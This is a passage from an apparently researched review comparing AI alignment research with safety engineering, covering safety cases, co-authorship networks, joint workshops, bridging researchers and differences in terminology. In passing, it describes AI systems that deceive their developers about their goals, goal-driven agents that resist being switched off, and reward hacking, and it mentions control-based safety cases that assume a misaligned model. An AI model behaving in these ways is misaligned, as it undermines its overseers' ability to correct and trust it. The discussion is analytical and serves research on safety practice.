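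Another complaint is about Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, which would in effect put an AI system on trial. The International AI Safety Report cites this recommendation. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. Citing the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, they add that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them.

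They don't say why the authorities rejected the idea, and the two groups may not mean the same thing by it. One may mean a second case that opposes the safety case, as a prosecution opposes a defence, while the other may mean a single document that replaces the safety case. The rejection is a reason to be careful with risk cases, but it doesn't settle whether an opposing case would be useful for AI.

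Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn safety cases into hard standards. They argue that safety cases are meant to let a company make an argument that fits its own system instead of following fixed rules. But Clymer and colleagues recommended hard standards only "where appropriate", and recommended flexible guidelines too, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

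Their most important criticism is that the alignment papers concentrate on the moment of deployment. In other industries, work on a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its test flights. An AI developer might similarly remove material about biological weapons from the training data, or reject a design whose reasoning people can't read. A safety case that begins with tests of the finished model can leave out these decisions.

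Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment, and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after deployment and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. The gap is therefore mainly before deployment. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case sometimes begins before development, but use deployment as their main example.

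A later UK AI Security Institute paper by Hilton and colleagues covers earlier stages in more depth. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but dislike the paper's proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They also disagree with its suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for systems with low capabilities, because they think more capable systems need a more careful organisation around them.

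Feakins and colleagues name four documents that say little or nothing about development, but most of their other criticisms rest on one document each. They call their list illustrative and don't report how many of the 13 have each fault. They also come from the field whose methods they recommend. Their evidence is enough to show that some influential alignment papers depart from engineering practice, but not how common each departure is.

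Some of the departures are hard to avoid. In older industries, standards and regulations help determine what level of safety a company has to demonstrate, and Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI has no equivalent. The example thresholds in the two 2024 papers illustrate the problem. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment, while Buhl and colleagues give one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a deployment lasting a year, these differ by a factor of 10,000. Both thresholds are only illustrations, but an engineer assessing a brake system would have much less freedom to choose one. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as large language models.

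### Citing a method and using it

A citation study would count all 13 documents as contact between the fields, since each draws on engineering in some way. According to Feakins and colleagues, though, the alignment papers have borrowed more of the form of a safety case, such as its definition, diagrams and division into claims and evidence, than of the work behind it. That work consists of identifying hazards early, reducing the risk from each one, recording the remaining risk and having someone take responsibility for accepting it.

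Their own example shows the difference. It starts from the claim that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe and considers two ways it might, by helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or by deceiving its developers about its goals. For each, the argument covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. In their sketch of the weapons risk, the training data contain dangerous information, and the developer can't remove all of it. Training the model on human feedback makes it less likely to give out that information but doesn't work perfectly, so the developer adds another safeguard. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

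The example is a sketch, and nobody has shown that it would make a real AI system safer. It also shows engineers reading alignment research closely. Much of the evidence it cites comes from alignment papers, and one source is a LessWrong post by Evan Hubinger on how likely deceptive AI is.

A reference count also doesn't show whether a paper has understood the engineering source it cites. Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI companies should report safety test results from both before and after they add safeguards. They said that under a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading, because military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it leaves service. They suspect that Bowen and colleagues may have taken this reading from alignment papers on safety cases.

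References to the other field can also be hostile. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, 5.5% of the AI ethics papers that refer to AI safety confront it directly, compared with 0.9% of the AI safety papers that refer to ethics. The engineers' criticism of alignment safety cases is much friendlier, but much of it explains what the cited papers got wrong. A study that scored the tone of each reference as well as counting it could separate critical papers from those that build on the other field's results.

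A reference count can also miss influence, because a field can follow a practice without citing the people who developed it. Feakins and colleagues compare the test results and model descriptions that AI companies publish to the hazard logs that engineers keep. They also see a parallel between the companies' capability levels, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and safety integrity levels, which set stricter requirements for riskier parts of a system. The companies may have taken these ideas from engineering, directly or through other people, or come up with them independently. If they cite no engineers, a reference count can't show which happened.

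Measuring the use of methods requires reading the papers and recording what their authors did. Navaie similarly scored eight alignment papers on eight principles of good evidence, with agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The papers scored close to zero in every area of alignment covered on the principle of keeping a structured record of uncertainties and stating the remaining risk as a number. Eight papers are too few to describe the field, but the same approach would work on safety cases. Two people could check each safety case for a list of hazards, measures taken during development and a named person who accepted the remaining risk.

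## How many researchers work on both sides?

No published study seems to have counted the authors who publish in both alignment and safety engineering venues. The closest measurement is Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, which compares AI safety with AI ethics and includes no safety engineering venue. The other evidence comes from the programmes of a few workshops where engineers and AI researchers meet, and from the careers of people who have worked on both sides. This evidence suggests that few people have done so and that most of them started out as engineers.

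### The safety and ethics network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. For the network, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564.

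The study reports a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six co-authorship links join two people from the same field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. Both results are statistically significant.

The homophily figure is hard to interpret because many authors belong to both fields. An author is "pure" safety if all the keyword matches in their papers come from the safety list, "pure" ethics if they all come from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) are mixed.

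These mixed authors don't seem to be a separate group in the homophily calculation. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. If every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, these percentages imply about 36 links between the fields and 77 ethics–ethics links for every 100 safety–safety links. Then 177 of 213 links are within a field, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

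So the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would exclude the people most likely to connect the fields. If they were assigned to a side, the paper is wrong to describe the 83.1% as links between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics.

The two fields are still divided. If authors had ignored field when choosing collaborators, homophily would have been about 51% with the same numbers of links. The share of authors counted as mixed is probably too high, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation" and the ethics keywords include "transparency". Someone with nine safety papers could be counted as mixed after mentioning transparency in a tenth paper.

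Another headline claim is that a few people hold the two fields together. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. In almost any co-authorship network, many of the short paths run through a few prolific people. (The abstract, including the version of Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, attributes a similar result to 5% of papers, but the figures in the results are for authors.)

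The evidence that these connections are unusually fragile is weaker still. When the 100 best-connected authors are removed, the top 1% carry none of the paths, but the same happens in both null models, probably because this removes nearly all of the 46. For the top 5%, the share falls from 88.1% to 50.8% after 200 removals in the real network, but much further, from 77.0% to 18.3%, in a randomly rewired one. Roytburg and Miller write that the real network deteriorates far faster than the null models, which these numbers contradict.

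Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily to 90.7%, so they evidently work across the fields more than other authors do. This is a better argument for the importance of prolific authors.

The five-link result holds up better, but the gap is modest. Two ethics researchers can reach each other within five links in 15.0% of cases, less often than a safety researcher can reach an ethics researcher. Within seven links, the difference between cross-field pairs and the same-field average is no longer statistically significant.

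In the collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified, only 59 safety and ethics papers, under 2%, tried to work through the two fields' disagreements and find common ground. Many researchers may therefore publish in both fields without connecting them.

Alignment and safety engineering would probably look further apart than AI safety and AI ethics do. AI safety and ethics researchers both publish at NeurIPS and the natural language processing conferences, so they have plenty of chances to meet. Safety engineers mostly go to SafeComp, DSN and similar meetings. Those who do present at AI conferences are probably missing from this sample, because their main workshop there, SafeAI, publishes its papers in a separate series.

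### A map of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, the forum post by PhD students at Columbia, maps alignment research more directly. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Under 10% have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between others in the network. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and companies.

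If movement between employers holds alignment together, it could also connect alignment to engineering. *What holds AI safety together?* can't show whether any of the people who moved came from safety engineering, because its map classifies people by type of institution, not by discipline. An engineer at the University of York and a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley would both be classified as academics.

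It is unlikely that many did. The students picked the papers by hand because they wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers and followed X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the publications of prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists:

- the best AI safety posts on LessWrong
- recommendations from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley
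- Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard
- the references in Dan Hendrycks's textbook

Engineers are most likely to be included through the textbook, because it has a chapter on safety engineering. But that chapter draws largely on older work about accidents and organisations, which wouldn't qualify as AI safety papers from the past decade.

Readers of the post complained that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested adding the output of similar programmes, which might bring the total to 400 or 500. That would make the map more representative of alignment research, but it wouldn't help much in counting researchers who work on both sides, because those programmes mostly train alignment researchers. Adding the SafeComp workshop papers would be more useful for that count.

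### Where the two sides meet

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering has met alongside SafeComp every year since 2018. The first call for papers, WAISE (2018), lists "the values alignment problem" and all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. So within two years of that paper, some safety engineers knew alignment's main research agenda well enough to ask for work on it.

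The organisers of that first workshop came from the French research institute CEA LIST, the IT company Atos and the universities of York and Bath. The workshop's six-member steering committee included three people from the AI safety side: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, his colleague Mark Nitzberg, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. It also included Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars. But joining a steering committee takes less commitment than writing a paper, and a topic listed in a call for papers may attract no submissions.

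WAISE is also small. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024) contains 36 papers from four workshops, including WAISE. The workshops accepted an average of nine papers each, from an average of 16 submissions.

SafeAI is the equivalent workshop on the AI side, held at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists the full programme of the fifth edition, which took place in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. The organisers included John McDermid, a safety engineer at York; Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin; and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

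Researchers from both sides presented work there. Russell and three co-authors presented a paper on learning a reward from several human teachers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another alignment researcher, co-wrote one on adversarial attacks. Ibrahim Habli and three York colleagues presented a paper on transferring safety assurance for machine learning from one setting to another. Russell and Nitzberg joined a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, and Martin Rothfelder of Siemens gave a talk on driverless regional trains.

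None of the 28 accepted papers seems to have both an alignment researcher and a safety engineer among its authors, so the papers show less contact between the fields than this line-up suggests. Two have "reward" in their titles, four have "assurance", and about ten are about attacks on models or ways to resist them. The group debate at the end of each session may have added a little contact, but Russell's paper and Habli's were in different sessions.

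Engineers also seem more willing to attend AI conferences than alignment researchers are to attend engineering ones. At least eight people who organised, reviewed for, spoke at or wrote papers for SafeAI in 2023 are also in the main programme of SafeComp in 2026, including Castillo-Effen, Rothfelder and Simon Burton of York. All eight are engineers or work on assurance. Russell, Nitzberg, Mallah, Hadfield-Menell and Yampolskiy are not in the SafeComp programme, although alignment researchers may have gone to WAISE, which has its own programme.

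A sister workshop, AISafety, meets at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that the edition of 4 August 2024, in Jeju, South Korea, received 11 submissions and accepted eight. McDermid and Mallah were again among the organisers, and one of the two keynotes was about certifying machine learning for aircraft. Judging by their titles, none of the eight papers is about alignment. The 2025 programme published by IJCAI (2025) does not list the workshop, but the programme's numbering has gaps, so the workshop may have continued.

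| Meeting | Edition | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE, at SafeComp | Florence, September 2024 | 64 across four workshops | 36 across four workshops |
| SafeAI, at AAAI | Washington, February 2023 | 48 | 17 full papers, 11 posters |
| AISafety, at IJCAI | Jeju, August 2024 | 11 | 8 |

Engineering conferences continue to add workshops on AI. *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)’s Report* (Li, 2026) describes the first workshop on AI safety and security at the 2026 European Dependable Computing Conference. The workshop accepted seven of 18 submissions. SafeComp added two workshops on AI that year, including one about people relying too much on AI in safety-critical work.

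The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is much larger than any of these workshops. Its first conference was at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to the foundation ICT4Peace. Its second drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Russell is the association's president and Nitzberg its interim executive director, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Both were members of WAISE's first steering committee.

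However, the association's purpose is to bring together AI safety and AI ethics. The best-known speakers at its first conference were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Kate Crawford, none of whom is a safety engineer. Engineers have some presence in the proceedings, where one of the 58 items IASEAI lists is on homologation, the official approval a product such as a car needs before it can be sold. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in those proceedings, complain that even this conference's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

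York has taken the slower route of training people. The University of York (2023) announced a publicly funded doctoral centre called SAINTS (Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems), which it described as the UK's only multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted entirely to AI safety. Habli directs it. In a report on the launch by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, Habli said that existing safety methods meant "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". One partner is NATS, the air traffic control company (University of York, *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*).

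The first SAINTS students started in the 2024/25 academic year, so few, if any, will have finished. Given its leadership and partners, the centre seems more likely to produce engineers who understand AI than alignment researchers who understand engineering. Some graduates may still join AI companies, which would connect the fields in a way that joint workshops don't.

### People who have worked on both sides

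McDermid has worked on hazard analysis for software since the early 1990s and has probably organised joint events for longer than any other engineer. As well as the workshops in Washington and Jeju, McDermid helped to run the 2021 edition of SafeAI (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, was also an organiser that year.

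McDermid also co-wrote the 2025 International AI Safety Report with Russell, Bengio and about 90 others. In a simple co-authorship network, that report alone would put McDermid one link from Russell. Habli, who has often written with McDermid, would be two links from Russell. Under the Columbia students' more realistic weighting, the link between McDermid and Russell would be about a tenth as strong as if the two had written a paper alone.

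Habli's publications have moved closer to alignment over time. The 2020 paper with Francis Rhys Ward was about safety arguments for interpretable machine learning, and the 2023 SafeAI paper was about assuring autonomous systems. The closing slides from KTH list Habli on a panel on AI and the law at SafeComp in 2025. The 2026 paper with Feakins and Morgan deals directly with alignment researchers' safety cases. Habli wrote the 2023 and 2026 papers with other engineers, but Ward is known for alignment research on deception by AI systems. A co-authorship study could therefore find one link between Habli and alignment, but it would miss Habli's criticism of alignment research and alignment researchers' citations of Habli.

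Heidy Khlaaf has worked more closely with AI developers. Khlaaf trained in formal verification and worked at Adelard, a London consultancy that assesses safety-critical software. In 2019 Khlaaf and Robin Bloomfield, one of the engineers behind *Assurance 2.0*, co-wrote an article on assuring machine learning. In 2022 Khlaaf and four OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code, based on work on the company's Codex model. This is the clearest case here of the two groups developing a method together. Khlaaf later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and is now a prominent critic of how AI companies use the word "safety".

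Carmen Carlan is less well known but fits the definition of a bridging author better than most. In 2024 Carlan was lead author of a paper on keeping safety cases for frontier AI up to date after deployment. At SafeComp in 2026, Carlan and three co-authors presented a way to search accident and incident reports for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. A count of conference papers would include only the second, because the first was a preprint.

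Mykel Kochenderfer's research at Stanford contributed to the international standard for aircraft collision avoidance. Kochenderfer now co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety and published a textbook on validation algorithms in 2026. The center has hosted Anthropic's head of safeguards as an invited speaker. Kochenderfer's career spans aviation and AI safety, but much of the work concerns decision-making systems in general, so whether it counts as alignment research depends on the definition.

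Russell is the best example of an alignment researcher who has spent time with safety engineers. His record with them is mainly committee work, a panel and a paper at an AI conference, with no SafeComp paper. Safety engineers have reason to learn about AI because their industries are putting it into cars and aircraft. Alignment researchers have less reason to learn how certification works, since they seldom have to certify anything.

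These examples were easy to find because the people are prominent or appear in programmes, so they are not a sound basis for estimating a total. The total would also depend heavily on what counts as alignment research. Researchers who study hardware faults in neural networks may publish at both DSN and ICML, and a broad count of shared authors could include hundreds of them. If the alignment side included only work on making AI systems do what people intend, the number would probably be in the dozens, but that is a guess.

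A first count would be fairly easy. dblp lists who has published at SafeComp and its workshops, and the LessWrong post on AI safety's share of machine-learning research has public data on 2,328 safety papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Matching the two lists would miss Carlan's preprint and probably Khlaaf's work, so a second pass should add preprints on safety cases and the UK AI Security Institute's publications.

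## Do the two sides mean the same things by the same words?

Both fields write about safe, reliable and robust systems, and their definitions often look similar. The main difference is that alignment researchers mostly ask whether a system does what people intended, while safety engineers ask how it could hurt someone. Counting words wouldn't reveal this difference, since both fields use many of the same ones.

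The table below compares definitions from each side. On the engineering side, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains the terms to people who work on AI, and *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) quotes a general international vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723. On the AI side, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, provides a glossary, and the definitions of safety and robustness come from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) and a survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Most of the AI definitions cover AI safety in general, not just alignment.

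| Term | Safety engineering | AI safety and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Khlaaf: preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way | *AI Safety vs. AI Security*: avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, despite uncertain inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use |
| Reliability | Probasco and colleagues, from the standard: performing as required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh: predictable performance, including with noisy data and in new situations |
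| Robustness | Probasco and colleagues, from the standard: keeping up a level of performance in a variety of circumstances | *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*: remaining reliable when conditions are not ideal |
| Risk | Khlaaf: the probability of a hazard combined with its severity | Bengio and colleagues: how severe and how likely a harm is |
| Assurance | Feakins and colleagues, on safety cases: a compelling, defensible argument about a system, from development until after deployment | Bengio and colleagues: determining whether a system performs as intended |
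| Verification | Khlaaf, by example: testing unusual inputs that may lead to unknown failures and hazards | Bengio and colleagues: giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification |
| Specification | Khlaaf, on requirements: a statement of what a system must do to satisfy people's intent or needs | Bengio and colleagues: a specific definition of desired behaviour |

The two fields define risk and specification similarly, and engineers would also accept the AI definition of verification. This is partly because AI researchers borrowed the words from engineering. Bengio and colleagues note that specification, verification and assurance are central to systems engineering. They also warn that other authors define these terms differently, so their glossary doesn't show how alignment researchers in general use them.

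### Shared words with different meanings

The most important word in the AI definition of safety is "unintended". An airbag that inflates fast enough to save an adult can injure a small child in the front seat. Engineers treat this as a safety problem even though the airbag works as intended. Under the AI definition, it is a safety problem only if a side effect that the designers foresaw counts as unintended.

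Engineers define reliability for a given time and given conditions, so a pedestrian detector that fails only in fog could still be reliable if those conditions exclude fog. A machine-learning researcher who expects the detector to cope with new situations would call it unreliable. AI papers also use the word loosely. Probasco and colleagues found that abstracts often say a method "produces reliable results", which leaves out both the time and the conditions.

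The two definitions of robustness are nearly the same, but AI papers mostly use the word to compare methods. If a new detector keeps 70% of its accuracy in fog and the previous best kept 60%, the new one is more robust, but a car manufacturer still needs to know whether 70% is enough.

The two sides share a definition of risk but differ in emphasis. Khlaaf multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. Suppose one failure would harm ten people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, while another would harm 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 people a year, so they count as equal risks. Navaie argues that alignment has to limit the worst outcomes, because extreme events are hard to rule out and some failures result from deliberate attacks. On that view, the second failure deserves more attention. Khlaaf accepts that nobody can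 yet calculate failure probabilities for AI systems as engineers do for hardware, which makes the shared definition hard to apply.

The two fields differ most clearly in what they mean by "assurance". Bengio and colleagues define it by what a system is intended to do. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), engineers commonly start by listing the hazards and how they could arise, then divide the safety argument by hazard. An argument that starts from intended behaviour can easily miss a hazard that nobody thought of when specifying that behaviour.

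"Red teaming" has changed meaning more than any other term in the table. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that its developer can fix them. Khlaaf suggests calling this boundary testing or stress testing. A security manager who read that an AI company had done red teaming might wrongly conclude that the company could detect an intruder.

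### Different words for similar ideas

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The nearest idea in engineering is safe shutdown, which means bringing a machine into a state where it can't do harm. For example, an anti-lock brake controller that detects a fault in itself switches off and leaves the driver with ordinary brakes. Bengio and colleagues use a third word, "interruptibility", in their guidance on AI agents.

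Unlike a brake controller, an AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe corrigibility research as being about "uncooperative agents".

Engineers have to work out which state is safe, a question the term "corrigibility" doesn't cover. Switching off an aircraft's engines in flight doesn't make the aircraft safe, and an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

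Another pair is distribution shift and the operational design domain. Distribution shift happens when a system receives data unlike the data it learned from. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather for a self-driving car. Both concern systems leaving the conditions they were built for. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a similar connection when it describes work on distribution shift as an effort to make an AI system's components more reliable.

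But people write the design domain in terms that an inspector can check, whereas nobody can list everything a large set of training data covers. A car can therefore meet unfamiliar data without leaving its design domain, for example when a pedestrian carries a mattress across an approved street on a sunny day. General-purpose AI models have no design domain. Khlaaf proposes writing one for each use and assessing the risks of each use separately, much as regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

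Reward hacking resembles what engineers call a systematic failure, which comes from the design and recurs until someone changes it. Engineers distinguish this from a random failure, which happens when a part wears out or radiation damages it. In reward hacking, too, the fault is there from the start, in the criterion for the reward. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty rule and rewrite it, but the design of a machine-learning model, as Khlaaf says, determines only how it learns and not what it learns. Changing the reward may lead the model to another shortcut.

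### When a system does what people intended and still causes harm

Khlaaf's main criticism is that the AI community confuses meeting a system's requirements with preventing harm. In Khlaaf's argument, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of the people it serves, and value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Intent and needs depend on what people value, so Khlaaf concludes that value alignment is a type of system requirement.

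Khlaaf considers safety a separate matter. Engineers look for hazards that can arise whether or not a system meets its specification, then add functions that make those hazards less likely or less harmful. Developers who take "it does what we intended" as proof of safety might skip this work. Khlaaf therefore argues that alignment is not enough for safety and shouldn't count as part of it.

In the example of a self-driving car, one system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

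Suppose a car has only the first requirement and its passenger wants to take the next exit. The car changes lanes in time, but a motorcyclist behind it has to brake at 5 metres per second squared to slow from 25 to 15 metres per second within two seconds. The motorcyclist falls and breaks a leg. The car did what its passenger and manufacturer intended. With the second requirement, it would have stayed in its lane and missed the exit.

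An alignment researcher could reply that neither the passenger nor the manufacturer wanted to hurt a motorcyclist. Intent can include avoiding harm, so a car aligned with what people want, and not only with their request, would have waited. This is a fair reading, because Bengio and colleagues' definition of alignment includes intended values as well as intended behaviour, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* also ties safety to human intent and values.

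The reply also exposes a weakness in Khlaaf's distinction. The braking limit is a requirement, so a car that obeys it meets its requirements. The limit counts as a safety requirement because somebody derived it from an assessment of how the car could cause harm.

But the reply doesn't explain how anyone would set that limit. The passenger's values don't specify exactly how hard other people may have to brake, so somebody has to think of the motorcyclist in advance, choose a limit, and check that the car obeys it. It is also unclear whose intent counts, since the motorcyclist had no say in what the car was for. Khlaaf partly anticipates the reply, arguing that developers need risk assessments and oversight however good their intentions are.

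Defining an aligned system as one that never causes harm people would object to would not help anyone find a problem before it caused an injury. It would avoid these questions by making the reply true by definition, and every injury would prove that the system had been misaligned.

Some harm doesn't come from any single system's goals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats alignment and robustness scores as properties of components, and accidents can happen without a faulty component, as with the brakes on the wet road. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly argues that harm can emerge from interactions between people and AI systems, so solving alignment would not necessarily prevent it.

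Suppose that one AI system in a hospital summarises patients' notes and another warns doctors about allergies when they order a drug. The doctors ask for shorter summaries, so the first system leaves out allergies, since the second one covers them. The pharmacy then asks for fewer repeated warnings, so the second system stops mentioning allergies that are already in the notes. Both requests are reasonable, and each system does what it was asked to do. But a patient who is allergic to penicillin then gets penicillin, because neither system mentioned the allergy. Someone would have to analyse the whole prescribing process to catch this.

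Khlaaf is right that meeting people's intent isn't enough, but the accusation of confusion fits some alignment work better than other work. Safety cases that rely on control don't assume that an AI system shares anyone's values. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* agrees with Balesni and colleagues' approach, which assumes that the system is misaligned and doesn't rely on alignment to argue that it is safe. Khlaaf's objection applies directly to definitions of assurance as checking whether a system "performs as intended".

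*What Is AI Safety?* raises the opposite concern, about letting engineering define the field. Many research projects aim to prevent harm from AI without using recognisable engineering methods, and a definition based on those methods would exclude them. A definition based on preventing harm would include both kinds of work and be compatible with Khlaaf's definition of safety, which names a goal but no particular method.

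How people define safety can affect which tests they demand. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to AI companies' proposals to replace traditional safety assessments of military systems with broad capability tests. Those assessments cover properties such as reliability, robustness and availability, and a model could do well on a capability test without having any of them.

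### How AI papers used these words up to 2021

Two CSET studies from 2023 give figures on how AI researchers used some of these words between 2010 and 2021. They are now mainly of historical interest because their data end before most research on large language models. They also compare researchers with policymakers, not with safety engineers.

Probasco and colleagues took 12 terms from a risk management framework by the US standards agency, NIST, and added "trust". They left out "valid" and "accurate", which are too common in AI papers to be useful. Of 2,324,124 AI papers, 322,209 (14%) had at least one of the 13 terms in the title or abstract. For each term, the team then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 and compared how they used the term with NIST's definition.

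The follow-up, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), counted the citation clusters that contained at least one AI paper with each term. The table combines the two studies.

| Term | Use in the 50 most cited papers of 2021 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Over half as in NIST's definition; about a third on making non-AI systems reliable | 15,103 |
| Safety | About half as in NIST's definition; half on using AI to make something else safer | 9,120 |
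| Robustness | Mostly as in NIST's definition, often relative to another method | 8,758 |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds technical; a third on racial or gender bias and ways to reduce it | 7,334 |
| Security | About half on using AI for security; 8 papers mention it in passing; the rest closer to NIST's definition | 6,882 |
| Interpretability | Mostly on the outputs of deep learning | 4,070 |
| Trust | 40 papers also use another of the terms | 3,823 |
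| Privacy | Nearly all as in NIST's definition | 2,620 |
| Transparency | Largely as in NIST's definition | 1,867 |
| Explainability | Mostly in the phrase "explainable AI" | 1,802 |
| Resilience | Two-thirds as in NIST's definition; about a third on non-AI systems | 1,188 |
| Fairness | Mostly as in NIST's definition | 958 |
| Accountability | As in NIST's definition, but mostly studies of the idea with no specific proposal | 608 |

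When policymakers write about safety in this context, they mean the safety of the AI system. CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* reports that a "significant minority" of papers using reliability, safety, security or resilience were instead about using AI to improve some other system. That phrase is too mild for safety, where the share was about half, and for security, where only about 17 of the 50 papers came close to NIST's meaning.

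Papers that don't use "safety" in the policymakers' sense may still use it as engineers do. One of CSET's examples is a paper on using deep learning to detect whether workers are wearing safety helmets. A safety engineer would recognise that use of "safety", but the paper has nothing to do with alignment. A vocabulary study that included such papers on the AI side would make AI research look closer to safety engineering than it is.

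Reliability appeared in about 9% of the roughly 166,000 clusters. Toney and Probasco conclude that reliability, safety and robustness are general measures that researchers use throughout AI, whereas terms such as privacy and fairness mark more specific subjects. Some of the spread only reflects how common the words are. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) reports that "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers in 2021 and "accountability" in 276.

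Better evidence for their conclusion is that only 18 clusters had at least a quarter of their papers using any of the 13 terms. "Safety" was the most common term in only one of those 18, the cluster on testing and verifying neural networks.

*Trust Issues*, the later conference version of the first study, treats the differences as less serious. It compares the research papers with policy documents from five countries and finds that definitions differ, "but not excessively". Toney-Wails and colleagues also found 4,195 papers that mention both reliability and safety, but the count doesn't show whether each paper explains how the two properties are related or treats them as the same thing.

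### Words and engagement in safety and ethics papers

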